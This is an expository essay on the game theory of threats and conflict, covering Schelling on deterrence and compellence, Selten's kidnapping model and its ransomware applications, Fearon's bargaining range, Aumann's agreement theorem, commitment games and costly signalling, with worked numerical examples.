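# Why rational agents sometimes carry out the harms they threaten

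## What makes a threat believable, and why a believable threat might still be carried out

A threat is a declared or understood policy of harming another agent if it does, or fails to do, a particular thing. Governments threaten invaders with retaliation, kidnappers threaten hostages, and criminals who have encrypted a firm's files threaten to leave them unreadable unless the firm pays. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, treats these as one kind of problem, in which one agent can hurt another, the target, and wants to use that ability to change what the target does.

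People who threaten harm rarely want the harm itself. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished taking something by force from making someone hand it over. Except as revenge or sport, inflicting pain is useful only because of what people will do to avoid it, which is why Schelling wrote that "successful threats are those that do not have to be carried out". A kidnapper who kills the hostage, for example, has destroyed the only thing he had to sell. An executed threat, meaning a threatened harm that is actually inflicted, therefore looks like a loss for both sides, and it is puzzling that agents who reason well should ever end up with one.

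### Deterrence and compellence

A threat may aim to stop the target from acting or to make it act. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling kept the usual word "deterrence" for the first kind and coined "compellence" for the second. An agent that wants to deter makes its preparations and waits. For example, it lays a minefield, which explodes only if the target chooses to advance. It sets no deadline, and with luck nothing ever happens. An agent that wants to compel must usually start something itself and set a deadline, since otherwise the target can put off complying forever. It must also say how much it wants, because "go back" leaves open how far, while "stop where you are" is clear. Schelling illustrates the difference with two cars. A driver can keep another from advancing by parking across the road. To make a parked driver move, he has to drive at the parked car so fast that only the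 other driver can still prevent the crash.

Both kinds of threat need a matching assurance. "One more step and I shoot" gives the target a choice only if he also believes that stopping will save him. Schelling observed that ordinary blackmailers have trouble giving this assurance, because a victim who pays once has little reason to think the demands will end. A ransom demand is a compellent threat, and the kidnapper has to convince the family both that the hostage will die if they refuse and that he will live if they pay.

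### The credibility problem

Unlike a promise, which burdens its maker when it succeeds, a threat burdens its maker when it fails, as Slantchev (2014) points out in *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes on deterrence. Once the target has defied the threat, carrying it out can no longer change what the target did, and it usually brings the threatener new losses, such as retaliation, a longer prison sentence or a forfeited ransom. A target who foresees this will ignore the threat from the start. A credible threat is one that the threatener would carry out if defied, and Zagare, in *Perfect Deterrence Theory*, calls a threat credible when carrying it out would be rational. Wanting to be feared is a reason to make a threat, but the threatener needs a further reason to carry it out after it has failed.

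*Credible Threats* (Dufwenberg, Li and Smith, 2025) describes a game in which a target can share a sum of money with a deterrer or grab most of it. Sharing leaves 7 dollars for the target and 13 for the deterrer. After a grab, the deterrer can accept, which leaves 17 dollars for the target and 3 for itself, or punish, which leaves both with nothing. The deterrer wants the target to believe that it will punish a grab, but punishing would leave it 3 dollars worse off than accepting.

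Game theorists look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. A strategy is a complete plan, with an instruction for every situation, including those that never come up. This game has an equilibrium in which the target shares and the deterrer plans to punish any grab. The target does best to share, because it then gets 7 dollars instead of nothing, and the deterrer loses nothing by planning to punish, because it never has to do it. But the threat isn't believable, because if the target did grab, the deterrer would get 3 dollars by letting it go and nothing by punishing, so it would not punish.

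The economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter standard in 1965, now called subgame perfection. Each agent's plan must be the best available from every point in the game onwards, including points the players never expect to reach. When everyone sees all earlier moves, one can find such plans by starting at the last decision and reasoning backwards. Here the deterrer would accept a grab, so the target grabs. The standard therefore rules out the equilibrium that depends on an empty threat.

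To make punishment credible, something has to change the deterrer's payoffs or remove its options. Anger can do the former. In the model of Dufwenberg and colleagues, a deterrer who expected 13 dollars and can now get at most 3 suffers a frustration of 10, and dislikes the other player's gain in proportion to it. Accepting is then worth 3 − θ × 10 × 17, where θ measures how readily frustration turns into aggression, and punishing is worth 0. Any θ above 3/170, or about 0.018, makes the deterrer prefer to punish. Schelling's best-known device works on the options instead: an army that burns the bridge behind it has to fight, whatever it would have preferred when the enemy came. (Whether carrying out a failed threat can be rational in itself, because it was rational to be the sort of agent who would, is a separate dispute.)

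### When harm lies on the equilibrium path

An event is on the equilibrium path if it occurs with positive probability when every agent follows its equilibrium strategy. Punishment in the sharing equilibrium above is off the path, because the agents plan it but it never happens. In a simple game from Slantchev's notes, disaster is on the path. Two rivals each decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to escalate a crisis. If both escalate, each loses 5. If only one does, it gains 1 and the other loses 1. If neither does, nothing changes. In two of the equilibria, one side escalates and the other gives way. In a third, each side escalates with probability 1/5. Escalating and holding back then both yield an average of −0.2, so neither side can gain by changing its strategy, and both escalate in 1 case out of 25.

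Slantchev takes this third equilibrium to be the reasonable prediction for a real crisis. Zagare argues that in games of this type, known as Chicken, the collision cannot be an equilibrium because it is the worst result for both players, so rational players reach it only by accident. That is true only if players settle on a definite action; the 4 per cent chance of disaster arises because they randomise. Still, the example does little to explain why threats are carried out, because the harm comes from each side choosing without seeing what the other has chosen. In this game, a fully credible commitment that the rival sees in time removes the harm. If one side visibly burns its bridge beforehand, the other gives way for certain, and the committed side gets 1 instead of an expected −0.2.

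Credible threats can also fail because they do not hurt enough. In one of Zagare's games, the challenger prefers open conflict to the status quo, and the defender prefers conflict to giving in. Each knows the other's preferences, both threats are credible, and they fight. The game gives them no way to bargain first. It is harder to explain why a threat still ends in harm when it would hurt the target a great deal and the target could meet the demand.

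### Selten's kidnapping game

Selten (1976), in *Simple Game Model of Kidnapping*, built a model of that situation, and Iqbal, Masson and Abbott (2017), in *Kidnapping model*, set it out in full before extending it. A kidnapper takes a hostage and demands a ransom D. The family answers with an offer C, somewhere between nothing and D. The kidnapper then kills the hostage with probability

a(1 − C/D),

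where a is a fixed number between 0 and 1. A family that pays in full faces no risk, and a family that offers nothing faces a risk of a. If the kidnapper does not kill at this point, he can still choose between killing and releasing the hostage for C. Finally the police catch him with probability q, whichever he did. The hostage's death costs the family W. If the police catch the kidnapper after a release, the family gets its money back, so an offer of C costs it only (1 − q)C on average.

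Backward induction starts with the kidnapper's deliberate choice. Releasing the hostage brings him the ransom if he escapes and a prison term if he is caught. Killing the hostage brings no ransom, some loss even if he escapes, and a sentence at least as heavy if he is caught. Release is always better, so he never chooses to kill, and all the danger to the hostage comes from the formula.

Next comes the family. Each extra unit of money it offers lowers the chance of death by a/D, which means that the larger the demand, the less safety a given sum buys. Up to a certain demand it pays to give the kidnapper everything he asks. Beyond that the family does better to offer less than the full sum and accept some risk, and beyond a second point it offers nothing. Suppose that a = 0.5, q = 0.25 and W = 900. The family's best replies to four demands, and what they bring the kidnapper on average once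 the chance of capture has come off, are these:

| Demand | Family's best offer | Chance that the hostage dies | Kidnapper's average ransom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 400 | 0 | 300 |
| 600 | 300 | 1/4 | 169 |
| 800 | 200 | 3/8 | 94 |
| 1,200 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |

The kidnapper therefore asks for the largest sum that the family will pay in full. In general that is

D = [a/(1 + a)] × [W/(1 − q)],

which comes to 400 here. The family pays and nobody dies. A threat with a real chance of execution behind it has extracted the most it could, and the execution stays off the equilibrium path.

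Now suppose the kidnapper believes that W, the family's loss if the hostage dies, is 1,350, when it is still 900. By the same formula, he demands 600. The family offers 300, and the hostage dies with probability 1/4. The kidnapper was not bluffing, and the family believed his threat. It knew the exact odds and accepted them to halve the ransom, because its expected loss was about 394, against 450 if it had paid in full. A much smaller error would also have been dangerous. If the kidnapper overestimates W by a tenth, he demands 440, the family offers 380, and the hostage dies in about 7 cases out of 100. If he underestimates W, he loses money but nobody is harmed, since the family pays the lower demand at once. The family can't easily correct an overestimate, because every family wants its kidnapper to think it will pay little, so he has reason to doubt what it tells him.

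### What Selten assumes

Selten's model assumes the willingness to kill rather than deriving it, and Iqbal and colleagues call the killing "non-rational". *To pay or not* (Cartwright, Hernandez-Castro and Cartwright, 2019) applies the game to ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays, and shows that if *a* is zero, the best demand is zero too. A criminal who would never destroy the files out of spite will take any positive offer over nothing, so victims have no reason to offer more than a token amount. The threat's force depends on how likely the victim thinks destruction is, so a criminal may gain by limiting his own options, for example by refusing to read counter-offers. The paper also finds that the power to cheat does not help him, which is Schelling's point about assurances: if he would earn more by keeping the money and withholding the key than by honouring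 the deal, victims foresee this and pay nothing.

The extension by Iqbal and colleagues goes some way towards supplying a motive for killing. Selten's model assumes the police are equally likely to catch the kidnapper whether he releases or kills the hostage. Oddly, better policing then raises the ransom, because the family expects to recover its money more often and so will pay more. Doubling q to 0.5 in the example lifts the demand from 400 to 600. Iqbal and colleagues let the chance of capture after a release differ from the chance after a killing. If the police pursue killers harder, release remains the kidnapper's best choice. But if releasing the hostage makes his arrest more likely, perhaps because a freed hostage can describe him, killing may become the better choice. Their payoffs then imply a minimum ransom below which he would rather kill, which makes the threat credible even if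 he never acts in anger. However, a family that knew the minimum and could afford it would pay, so this rational motive makes the threat believable without explaining the hostage's death.

Some kidnappings end in a killing that seems to bring the captors nothing. The Red Brigades, an Italian militant group, seized the politician Aldo Moro in March 1978, held him for 55 days and killed him, which in hindsight did not improve their position. Crettez and Deloche (2009), in *A cliometric analysis of the Aldo Moro kidnapping and assassination*, adapted Selten's model to a non-monetary ransom and found a continuum of equilibria in which the hostage dies. *Modeling Hostage Taking* goes further and treats hostage-takers as unboundedly rational, arguing that the usual verdict of irrationality is largely unwarranted. The ransomware model suggests how a rational criminal might still carry out a threat.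 Cartwright and colleagues show that when victims differ widely in how much they value their files and the criminal cannot tell them apart, his most profitable demand may be one that only the high-value victims will pay. The others refuse and lose their files, even though the criminal judged the odds correctly.

Believable threats can work perfectly, and one view is that they never fail among fully rational agents, who would always find a settlement that both prefer to the harm. Another view, which comes largely from the study of war, is that such settlements exist, but the two sides sometimes can't find them because information is hidden, or can't rely on them because a promise might be broken. Models of long-running relationships suggest that a threatener has to inflict harm from time to time, because threats that it never enforces stop working. Some decision theorists hold that ideal agents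 would refuse to give in to any threat, so nobody would gain by making one, though harm could still follow if two such agents had committed themselves to conflicting policies.

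## The case that fully rational agents would always settle

In the kidnapping game, if the kidnapper has correctly judged the family's losses, the family pays the ransom and the hostage lives. Some theorists expect fully rational agents to settle every such dispute, because a settlement lets the two sides share what the harm would have destroyed. A participant in an online discussion about conflict between AI systems wrote that "sufficiently rational agents will never go to war", because they would agree on who would probably win and divide the resources accordingly.

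Economists reach a similar conclusion from the Coase theorem. Baliga and Sjöström (2013) explain in *Bargaining and War* that rational agents who can bargain freely and pay each other without restriction will choose whatever makes their combined gains largest, which war does not do. The theorem also requires complete information: each side must know the other's strength, aims and losses from fighting. The most careful version of the argument comes from the study of war, where each side backs its demands by threatening harm if the other refuses.

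### The bargaining range

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) imagines two states, A and B, dividing something worth 1, such as a territory. A's share is x and B's is 1 − x. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p and B with probability 1 − p. Fighting costs A cA and B cB, both greater than zero. Fearon measures these costs relative to the value of the prize, so they are larger when the states care less about it.

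Suppose that each side cares only about its average result. Fighting is then worth p − cA to A and 1 − p − cB to B. A prefers a peaceful split if

x > p − cA.

B prefers it if 1 − x > 1 − p − cB, which is the same as

x < p + cB.

Because both costs are positive, p − cA is below p + cB, and any possible split between the two is better for both sides than fighting. These splits make up the bargaining range. The range always includes x = p, so two agents who know the odds can do better than fighting by dividing the prize in proportion to their chances of winning it.

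In Fearon's example, two sides are bargaining over $100. Each can pay $20 to fight for all of it, with an even chance of winning, so fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each. Both are better off with any split that gives each side more than $30, which in whole dollars means a share between $31 and $69.

Suppose they fight anyway and A wins. A ends up with $80 and B has lost $20. Both would have done better if B had handed over the $100, and in this sense fighting is inefficient *ex post*, or after the event. But B would never have agreed to that beforehand, when it could expect to gain $30 on average by fighting. Fearon asks whether there was a deal *ex ante*, or before the event, that both sides preferred to fighting, and the bargaining range shows that there was. Both sides in the example expect to gain $30 by fighting, yet they still have reason to settle. Leaders' expectation of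 gain is therefore not enough to explain war, though many scholars had thought it was. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) uses the term "inefficiency puzzle" for the question of why the two sides sometimes fail to settle.

With complete information, even a very weak side should prefer paying to fighting. If A would win the $100 nine times out of ten and fighting costs each side $20, fighting is worth $70 to A and −$10 to B. B's best choice is to offer $70 and keep $30. Powell shows that this holds no matter how large the concession must be, because A receives only what it would expect from fighting, and B gains everything that fighting would have destroyed.

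Agents who always settle may still spend heavily on the ability to threaten. In a model that Baliga and Sjöström analyse, two countries first divide their resources between weapons and consumer goods. The richer one, South, then offers a payment, and North either takes it or attacks. Each side's chance of winning equals its share of the weapons, and the winner takes all the consumer goods. Suppose South has resources of 80 and North has 10, and a war would cost North 5 and South rather more than 10. By their formulas, North turns everything it has into weapons and South spends 20 on them. North would then have a one-in-three chance of winning South's remaining 60, so war would be worth 15 to it after its cost of 5. South pays 15 and nobody fights, but a third of the two countries' resources has gone into weapons.

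### Love of risk and indivisible stakes

Fearon assumes that there is one true probability of victory, that neither side likes risk for its own sake, and that the stakes are divisible. He also treats each state as a single agent that suffers the losses from any war it fights and does not enjoy fighting. A leader who collects the gains of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses may have no reason to settle. The same may be true of an agent whose pleasure in hurting its opponent outweighs what the opponent loses.

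Agents that dislike risk settle more easily. An agent that prefers a certain half to an even chance of all or nothing will accept a worse split to avoid the gamble of war. Two such agents would have some splits that both preferred to war even if the fighting itself did no damage. An agent that loves risk might reject every split. Fearon likens such a leader to a compulsive gambler and doubts that many have existed, with Hitler as a possible exception.

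Fearon argues that stakes that seem impossible to share needn't prevent a settlement, because most disputes involve several issues and money can usually make up the difference. A kidnapper can't divide a hostage, for example, but can adjust the ransom. Princes once bought, sold and partitioned land, and the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. Where payment won't work, the two sides can take turns or draw lots. Mafia families have reportedly used lotteries to share out construction contracts without a war. The Franco-Prussian War of 1870 grew out of a dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne. Nobody seems to have suggested that the rivals reign in alternate years, but Fearon attributes this to the conventions of the time, which would have made such a deal unworkable at home, rather than to the throne being impossible to share.

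Powell turned the lottery into a general argument. Suppose that A and B have equal chances of winning a war over a territory they cannot divide, and that fighting would destroy a fifth of its value. If the territory is worth 100, fighting is worth 40 to each side and tossing a coin is worth 50. More generally, if A would win with probability p and war would destroy a fraction d of the prize, war gives A p(1 − d), while a lottery with the same odds gives it p. Even agents who love risk would prefer the lottery, since it offers them the same gamble without the destruction. But the loser may fight anyway. Powell compares the lottery to arbitration, which saves the cost of a lawsuit only if the loser can't then go to court. He therefore classes disputes over indivisible stakes as cases where a deal fails because one side would break it.

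### Whether rational agents can disagree about who would win

The bargaining range also depends on both sides using the same p. If each side in the $100 example is certain of victory, each values fighting at $80, and no split gives both that much. With costs of $20 each, the range disappears even if both merely put their own chances of winning above 70 per cent. The historian Geoffrey Blainey thought that most wars begin with this kind of disagreement about relative strength.

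Fully rational agents should find it hard to disagree in this way. The economist John Harsanyi argued that two people's probabilities should differ only if their information does, so rational leaders who had seen the same evidence about their armies would reach the same odds. Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) extended the point to people who have seen different evidence. The theorem assumes that two people have a common prior, meaning that they would assign the same probabilities if neither had any private evidence. If their present probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that both people know the probabilities, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

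Aumann illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. Two people first treat every bias as equally likely, and then each privately sees one toss. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

The proof starts with the smallest set of possible situations that is common knowledge between the two people. The first person's evidence sorts these situations into groups, and his probability for the event is the same number, q₁, in every group, so his average over the whole set is also q₁. By the same reasoning, the second person's average is q₂. Both averages use the same set and the same prior, so q₁ = q₂.

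Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, applied this kind of reasoning to the decision to fight and explained it with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, the higher number wins and each pays a small fee. If either declines, nothing happens. If each plans to play only with a 4, 5 or 6, a 4 can do no better than tie, so both should decline with it. That leaves only 5s and 6s in play, so they should decline with a 5 for the same reason. Two 6s would also tie, and both players would pay the fee. In equilibrium they never play, because each would take the other's agreement as evidence of a high roll.

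Their theorem covers any conflict in which the two sides share a prior, the outbreak of war is common knowledge, and either side can choose a settlement instead. Consider all the situations in which war would break out. For both sides to want it, each side's average chance of winning must be at least its share of the settlement plus its cost of fighting. The two chances add up to 1, and so do the two shares. Adding the conditions together therefore gives

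1 ≥ 1 + cA + cB,

which is impossible if fighting costs anything.

Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), object that this result has little to do with beliefs. In Fey and Ramsay's games, one side can impose peace on an opponent who would strictly prefer to fight. A real opponent can reject an offer and attack, so the side making it has to guess how much will be enough. This seriously limits the theorem, because few agents under threat can impose a settlement.

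Aumann's theorem also requires that two people share a common prior and that their probabilities be common knowledge. It can fail if they merely know each other's probabilities. Aumann acknowledged that people who respect each other's opinions still disagree heartily, which might count against the common prior, though he thought errors of reasoning could also explain the disagreement. Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders lowered their own estimate of winning because an opponent stood firm. Real leaders may therefore not reason as Alice and Bob do, but the claim that fully rational agents would always settle is about agents who do, so this is not evidence against it.

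### Agents that can bind themselves to each other

Two agents can agree about everything and still each have reason to fight. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives an example with two players who can each fight or relinquish. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, it gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both relinquish, neither gets anything. Each player does better by fighting, whatever the other does, so both fight and get 2. They would average 5 each if they could toss a coin to decide who gives way and rely on the loser to do so.

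They can rely on it if each can make a commitment that depends on the other's. In Kalai and colleagues' model, each player may hand its choice to a device, which could be a contract, a lawyer or a computer program. The device picks a move after reading the other player's device. It can't respond to the other player's move, because such commitments may contradict each other. For example, if two shops each promise to charge $50 less than the other, they can't both keep their promises.

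In the fighting game, each device contains a joint plan, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback move. The plan is to decide by fair lottery who fights and who relinquishes. If the two plans match, the devices add the two numbers and drop any whole part. One player wins if the result is below a half, and the other wins if it is above. A player who picks its number at random makes every result equally likely, whatever number the other picks, so neither can rig the draw. If the plans differ, both devices make their fallback move and fight. A player who abandons the plan gets at most 2 instead of an average of 5, so neither abandons it.

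Kalai and colleagues proved a similar result for every finite two-player game. If the players could jointly bring about an outcome that gives each at least as much as it could guarantee itself alone, some pair of commitments makes that outcome an equilibrium, even though both players remain free not to commit. Agents that can make such commitments don't need a court to enforce a settlement, and they don't need to meet again. However, the theorem assumes complete information, and its commitment devices are mathematical constructions that may have no practical counterpart.

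### Why a better deal may still be missed

Both the bargaining range and the commitment theorem allow many settlements. In the $100 example, one side might hold out for $65 and the other for $60. Each demand falls within the range, but together they exceed $100. In the fighting game, mutual fighting and the fair lottery are both equilibria of Kalai and colleagues' commitment game.

Fixed rules of bargaining can remove this difficulty. If one side makes a single final offer and knows the other's costs, it offers just enough and the other accepts. In a 1982 model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, rational bargainers with complete information accept the first offer. But other rules can lead to different results. *The Power to Hurt* (2003) treats war as a costly form of bargaining and finds equilibria in which fully informed states fight even though both would have gained from an agreement.

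Powell considers this a weak explanation of war unless someone can show why rational agents would end up in an equilibrium that is worse for both. Kalai and colleagues think that parties who can talk beforehand will quite probably sign the same contract. *Commitment Design* (Xiong 2018), a preliminary paper, offers a proof that a suitably designed commitment procedure can always achieve an efficient result. These are good reasons to expect able agents to coordinate, but they do not prove that agents without an agreed procedure would do so.

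A settlement must also last. Powell argues that fully informed states may fight if one of them will soon be strong enough to demand more, even if it promises now not to. In his reading, Britain went to war in 1939 because it had grown surer that it could not accept what Hitler wanted. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that better information brings peace.

More often, each side knows things about itself that the other does not. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict involving AI systems, writes in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that removing such uncertainty "opens up peaceful equilibria", though this does not mean it guarantees peace. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends the commitment result to agents with secrets, provided that they can reveal them on condition that the other side does its part. Without such an arrangement,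 an agent may do better by misleading its opponent. If fighting would cost one side $40 in the $100 example, that side should accept anything over $10. But if it can convince the other side that fighting would cost it only $20, the other side has to offer it $30.

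## Private information: why a rational agent risks defiance

In the $100 example, an agent may not know whether its opponent is vulnerable and would settle for $10, or tough and would hold out for $30. Offering $30 always avoids a fight and leaves the agent with $70. Offering $10 leaves it with $90 if the opponent is vulnerable and otherwise leads to a fight, which is worth $30 to the agent. If one opponent in four is tough, the low offer brings 0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 30 = $75 on average. That is more than $70, so a rational agent makes the low offer and fights a quarter of the time. If more than a third of opponents were tough, it would offer $30 and never fight.

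This is known as the risk-return trade-off. A ransomware criminal who demands more than some victims will pay makes the same calculation. Some threats in the example end in harm even though nobody bluffs, misjudges the odds or acts in anger.

### How far to push

Fearon gives the trade-off a more general form. A challenger, A, and a deterrer, B, are again dividing something worth 1. A seizes a share x, and B can either live with what is left or retaliate by going to war, which A would win with probability p. War is worth 1 − p − cB to B, so B retaliates if

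cB < x − p.

Both sides know p, but only B knows its cost of fighting, cB. If A knew cB too, it would demand p + cB, the most B would accept rather than fight.

Suppose instead that A considers every cost between 0 and C equally likely. If it takes more than p, it meets retaliation with probability (x − p)/C and ends up with p − cA on average. Otherwise it keeps x. Its expected payoff is therefore

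[(x − p)/C](p − cA) + [1 − (x − p)/C]x.

Taking slightly more has a benefit and a cost. A gains the extra amount whenever B gives way, but a few more deterrers now fight, and each of those fights costs A the difference between x and p − cA. The two effects balance when

1 − (x − p)/C = (x − p + cA)/C.

Solving this gives A's best share,

x = p + (C − cA)/2,

and B then retaliates with probability (C − cA)/(2C).

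With p = 0.5, C = 0.5 and cA = 0.1, A takes 0.7 and B carries out its threat in 40 per cent of cases. In every case, B does what it would have said it would do had it been honest. The risk is worth taking for A, because it gets 0.58 on average and could get only 0.5 without any risk.

A's ignorance also helps some deterrers. One with a cost of 0.5 would keep nothing if A knew its cost, but here it keeps 0.3. A deterrer that fights does no worse than it would if A were informed, because A would then leave it only the value of fighting. A bears the whole loss, since it would average 0.75 with full information.

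Much of the risk in this example comes from deterrers that can fight at almost no cost. Suppose that the lowest possible cost is m instead of zero, with every cost between m and C still equally likely. A can now take p + m without risking retaliation. If it takes more than that, its best share is the same as before, but fewer deterrers have costs low enough to resist. Retaliation disappears once C − cA is at most 2m, which happens here when m reaches 0.2.

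| Deterrer's possible costs | Challenger's cost | Share taken | Threats carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 40% |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 25% |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.7 | none |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 20% |

When costs range from 0.2 to 0.5, A still knows little about its opponent, but no threat is carried out. In the last row, a challenger with more to lose from war takes less and faces retaliation less often, although each war does more harm.

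The threshold of 0.2 depends on the assumption that all costs in the range are equally likely. Suppose instead that B's cost is either 0.2 or 0.5, and that three deterrers in ten have the lower cost. A could still take 0.7 safely, but taking everything yields an average of 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.82. A therefore takes everything, and 30 per cent of deterrers retaliate. A challenger will gamble on not meeting the toughest deterrers if they are rare. Fearon proves that when costs can be as low as zero, a challenger whose own costs are small enough always runs some risk, for a broad class of distributions though not all. Private information can therefore lead rational agents to carry out threats, though in some cases even considerable uncertainty does not.

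### Why the challenger cannot simply ask

A could avoid these wars if B told it the truth. Fearon therefore lets B announce beforehand which interests it would fight for, and B loses nothing by making the announcement. Game theorists call such statements cheap talk. If some announcements led A to take less than others did, every deterrer, however weak, would make the one that led A to take least, and A would learn nothing from it. Fearon proves that A makes the same demand whatever B says, and that the risk of war is the same as if B had said nothing. The proof assumes that A does not choose its demand at random. Fearon suspected that the result holds without this assumption but could not prove it.

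Agents may also hide their strength. A state that explains how it would win a war may lose the advantage of surprise, and one that reveals how willing it is to fight may look like the aggressor. (Evidence that the other side could check would be different from a mere announcement.)

Fearon finds both kinds of concealment in July 1914. On 18 July Germany's foreign secretary told his ambassador in London to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later the Russian foreign minister warned that Russia could not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, because German leaders knew that Russia had reason to give it whether or not Russia meant to fight.

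The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, also hid information. He played down how firmly Germany supported Austria, because the truth would have made Germany look like the aggressor and might have lost him support at home and in Britain. For the same reason, he avoided asking the British government directly what it would do, and he pretended to go along with British proposals for a mediation conference. As a result, the British foreign secretary may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July. By then, diplomatic and military moves had made it harder for Austria and Germany to back down.

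This account shows how rational leaders could have misjudged each other, but it does not settle why the war happened. Some historians argue that Germany wanted the war. Fearon himself thinks that fear of Russia's growing power made German leaders more willing to risk one.

Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, the two sides disagreed about their relative strength. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while Japan's chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew how far its own army had improved over the previous decade. The Tsar's government did not want a war in Asia, but it made no real concessions over Korea or Manchuria because it expected the weaker side to settle for less. Japan would have gained by convincing the Russians that they were wrong, but they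 had no reason to believe its claims about the quality of its army, and revealing its war plans would have reduced its chances of winning.

Fearon's own doubts weaken this second example. If secrets about military strength often caused wars, we would expect leaders to treat an opponent's firmness as a sign of strength, but in his reading of the record they treat it as a sign of willingness to fight. He therefore suggests that the difficulty of predicting how a war will go may explain more disagreements about strength than secrets do. If so, the Russians may have had enough evidence to doubt their own strength but reasoned badly about it.

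### Calling a bluff

In Fearon's model, the deterrer never bluffs. When some agents do bluff, others have a reason to defy threats that might be real. Brito and Intriligator (1985), in *Conflict, War, and Redistribution*, studied two countries that can arm themselves and then demand resources from each other. With full information, one pays the other and there is no war. If only one country is fully informed, the other may commit in advance to a positive probability of war, because a country that always paid would invite bluffs.

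Baliga and Sjöström show that this can also happen without advance commitment. Suppose that in their example of weapons and consumer goods, North has a one in five chance of being tough, with the same cost of war as before. Otherwise it is weak, and war would cost it so much that it would never attack. War would cost South 25. South still spends 20 of its 80 on weapons, and a tough North still spends all of its 10 on them. A weak North does the same half the time, hoping to be paid off. When South sees that North is armed, it pays 15 two times out of three and otherwise refuses.

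Neither side can do better by changing its strategy. A weak North that bluffs gets 15 two times out of three, or 10 on average, the same as it would have if it stayed unarmed. South knows that one armed North in three is tough. If it refuses to pay, it is left with 60 against a bluffer and an average of 15 against a tough North, which averages 45, the same as if it pays. War breaks out when North is tough and South refuses, which happens in 1 case out of 15.

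War is more likely when South is richer. If South's resources rise to 150, the payment that would satisfy a tough North rises to 25, which makes bluffing more attractive. To keep weak Norths from always bluffing, South has to refuse 60 per cent of the time, and the probability of war rises from about 7 per cent to 12 per cent.

A better bargaining procedure might not prevent war. Suppose both countries' weapons are fixed at the levels in the first example, North can always attack, and South can always refuse to pay. Any procedure that guaranteed peace would have to give tough and weak Norths the same payment, because otherwise the type that got less would imitate the other. A tough North would need at least 15, leaving South with at most 45. But South would average 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 15 = 51 by paying nobody, so it would not take part. If at least a third of Norths were tough, South would rather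 pay them all and there would be no war.

### Signals that cost something

A deterrer can make its claims more believable by doing something that a less resolute one would be unwilling to do. Fearon mentions building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, stationing forces abroad and making public promises that would damage a leader politically if broken. But such signals don't remove the danger, and may increase it. An action that creates a real risk of war is convincing because a resolute state fears that risk less than others do. Fearon adds that a state may start a war to prove that it is stronger than others believe.

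Sorokin and Winter (2026), in *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation*, analyse a contest in which both sides run such a risk. Each side decides how far to escalate before it concedes, but a disaster that neither controls may strike first. Conceding in time is worth 1, winning is worth 1 plus a benefit that only the winner knows, and disaster is worth nothing. The side with more to gain holds out longer. If each side's benefit is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, their formulas give a 13 per cent chance of disaster, which rises to 21 per cent if the range is 0 to 2.

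More private information can also make disaster less likely. Suppose neither side knows exactly what it would gain by winning, and each side's private estimate lies between 0.5 and 1.5. Disaster then occurs in 27 per cent of cases. If both sides learn more about their own stakes, so that their estimates spread out to between 0 and 2 with the same average, the figure falls to 21 per cent. It falls because a side that learns it has little to gain concedes early, and the contest ends as soon as one side concedes. Sorokin and Winter prove this result for cases where the two sides start out alike and their benefits are unrelated. If the sides differ from the start, better information for only one can make disaster more likely. Their model leaves out bargaining, since each side can only continue or concede.

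Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Signals for Deterrence*, compare two ways for a defender to show resolve. It can spend resources before any challenge, for example on military exercises, and lose them whatever happens. Or it can stake its reputation on a promise to fight, and damage that reputation only if it is attacked and backs down. This damage is called an audience cost.

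Suppose that one defender in five is resolute and values the disputed prize at 3, while the others value it at 0.8. A defender wins 60 per cent of wars, and a war costs it 1.5, so only a resolute defender would fight without some extra reason to. War costs the challenger 0.4, and the prize is worth anything from 0 to 1.5 to it, with every value equally likely. A challenger that is sure of resistance attacks only if it values the prize at more than 1, which is true of one in three. The formulas of Sawada and colleagues then give these results:

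| What the defender can do | Chance of war | Defender's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Send no signal | 19% | 0.13 |
| Spend resources beforehand | 7% | 0.31 |
| Spend 0.1 under a rule fixed in advance | 7% | 0.40 |
| Create an audience cost of up to 0.6 | 11% | 0.29 |
| Create an audience cost above 1.02 | 33% | 0.57 |

Spending works because resolute defenders spend about 0.53, just enough that irresolute defenders gain nothing by imitating them. War then happens only when a resolute defender meets a challenger that nothing will deter. A small audience cost is less effective because some irresolute defenders bluff. Challengers know this, so they test the promise, and sometimes the defender meant it. A large audience cost ends bluffing by making irresolute defenders fight too. An irresolute defender loses 1.02 on average by fighting, so it will fight if it would lose more by backing down.

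In this example, a large audience cost leads to more war than having no signals at all. The defender still likes it best because it deters two challengers in three, which the defender values more than avoiding the extra wars. The signals that serve a deterrer best therefore may not be the ones that lead to the least harm. However, Sawada and colleagues note that there is little evidence that audience costs are usually large enough to have this effect.

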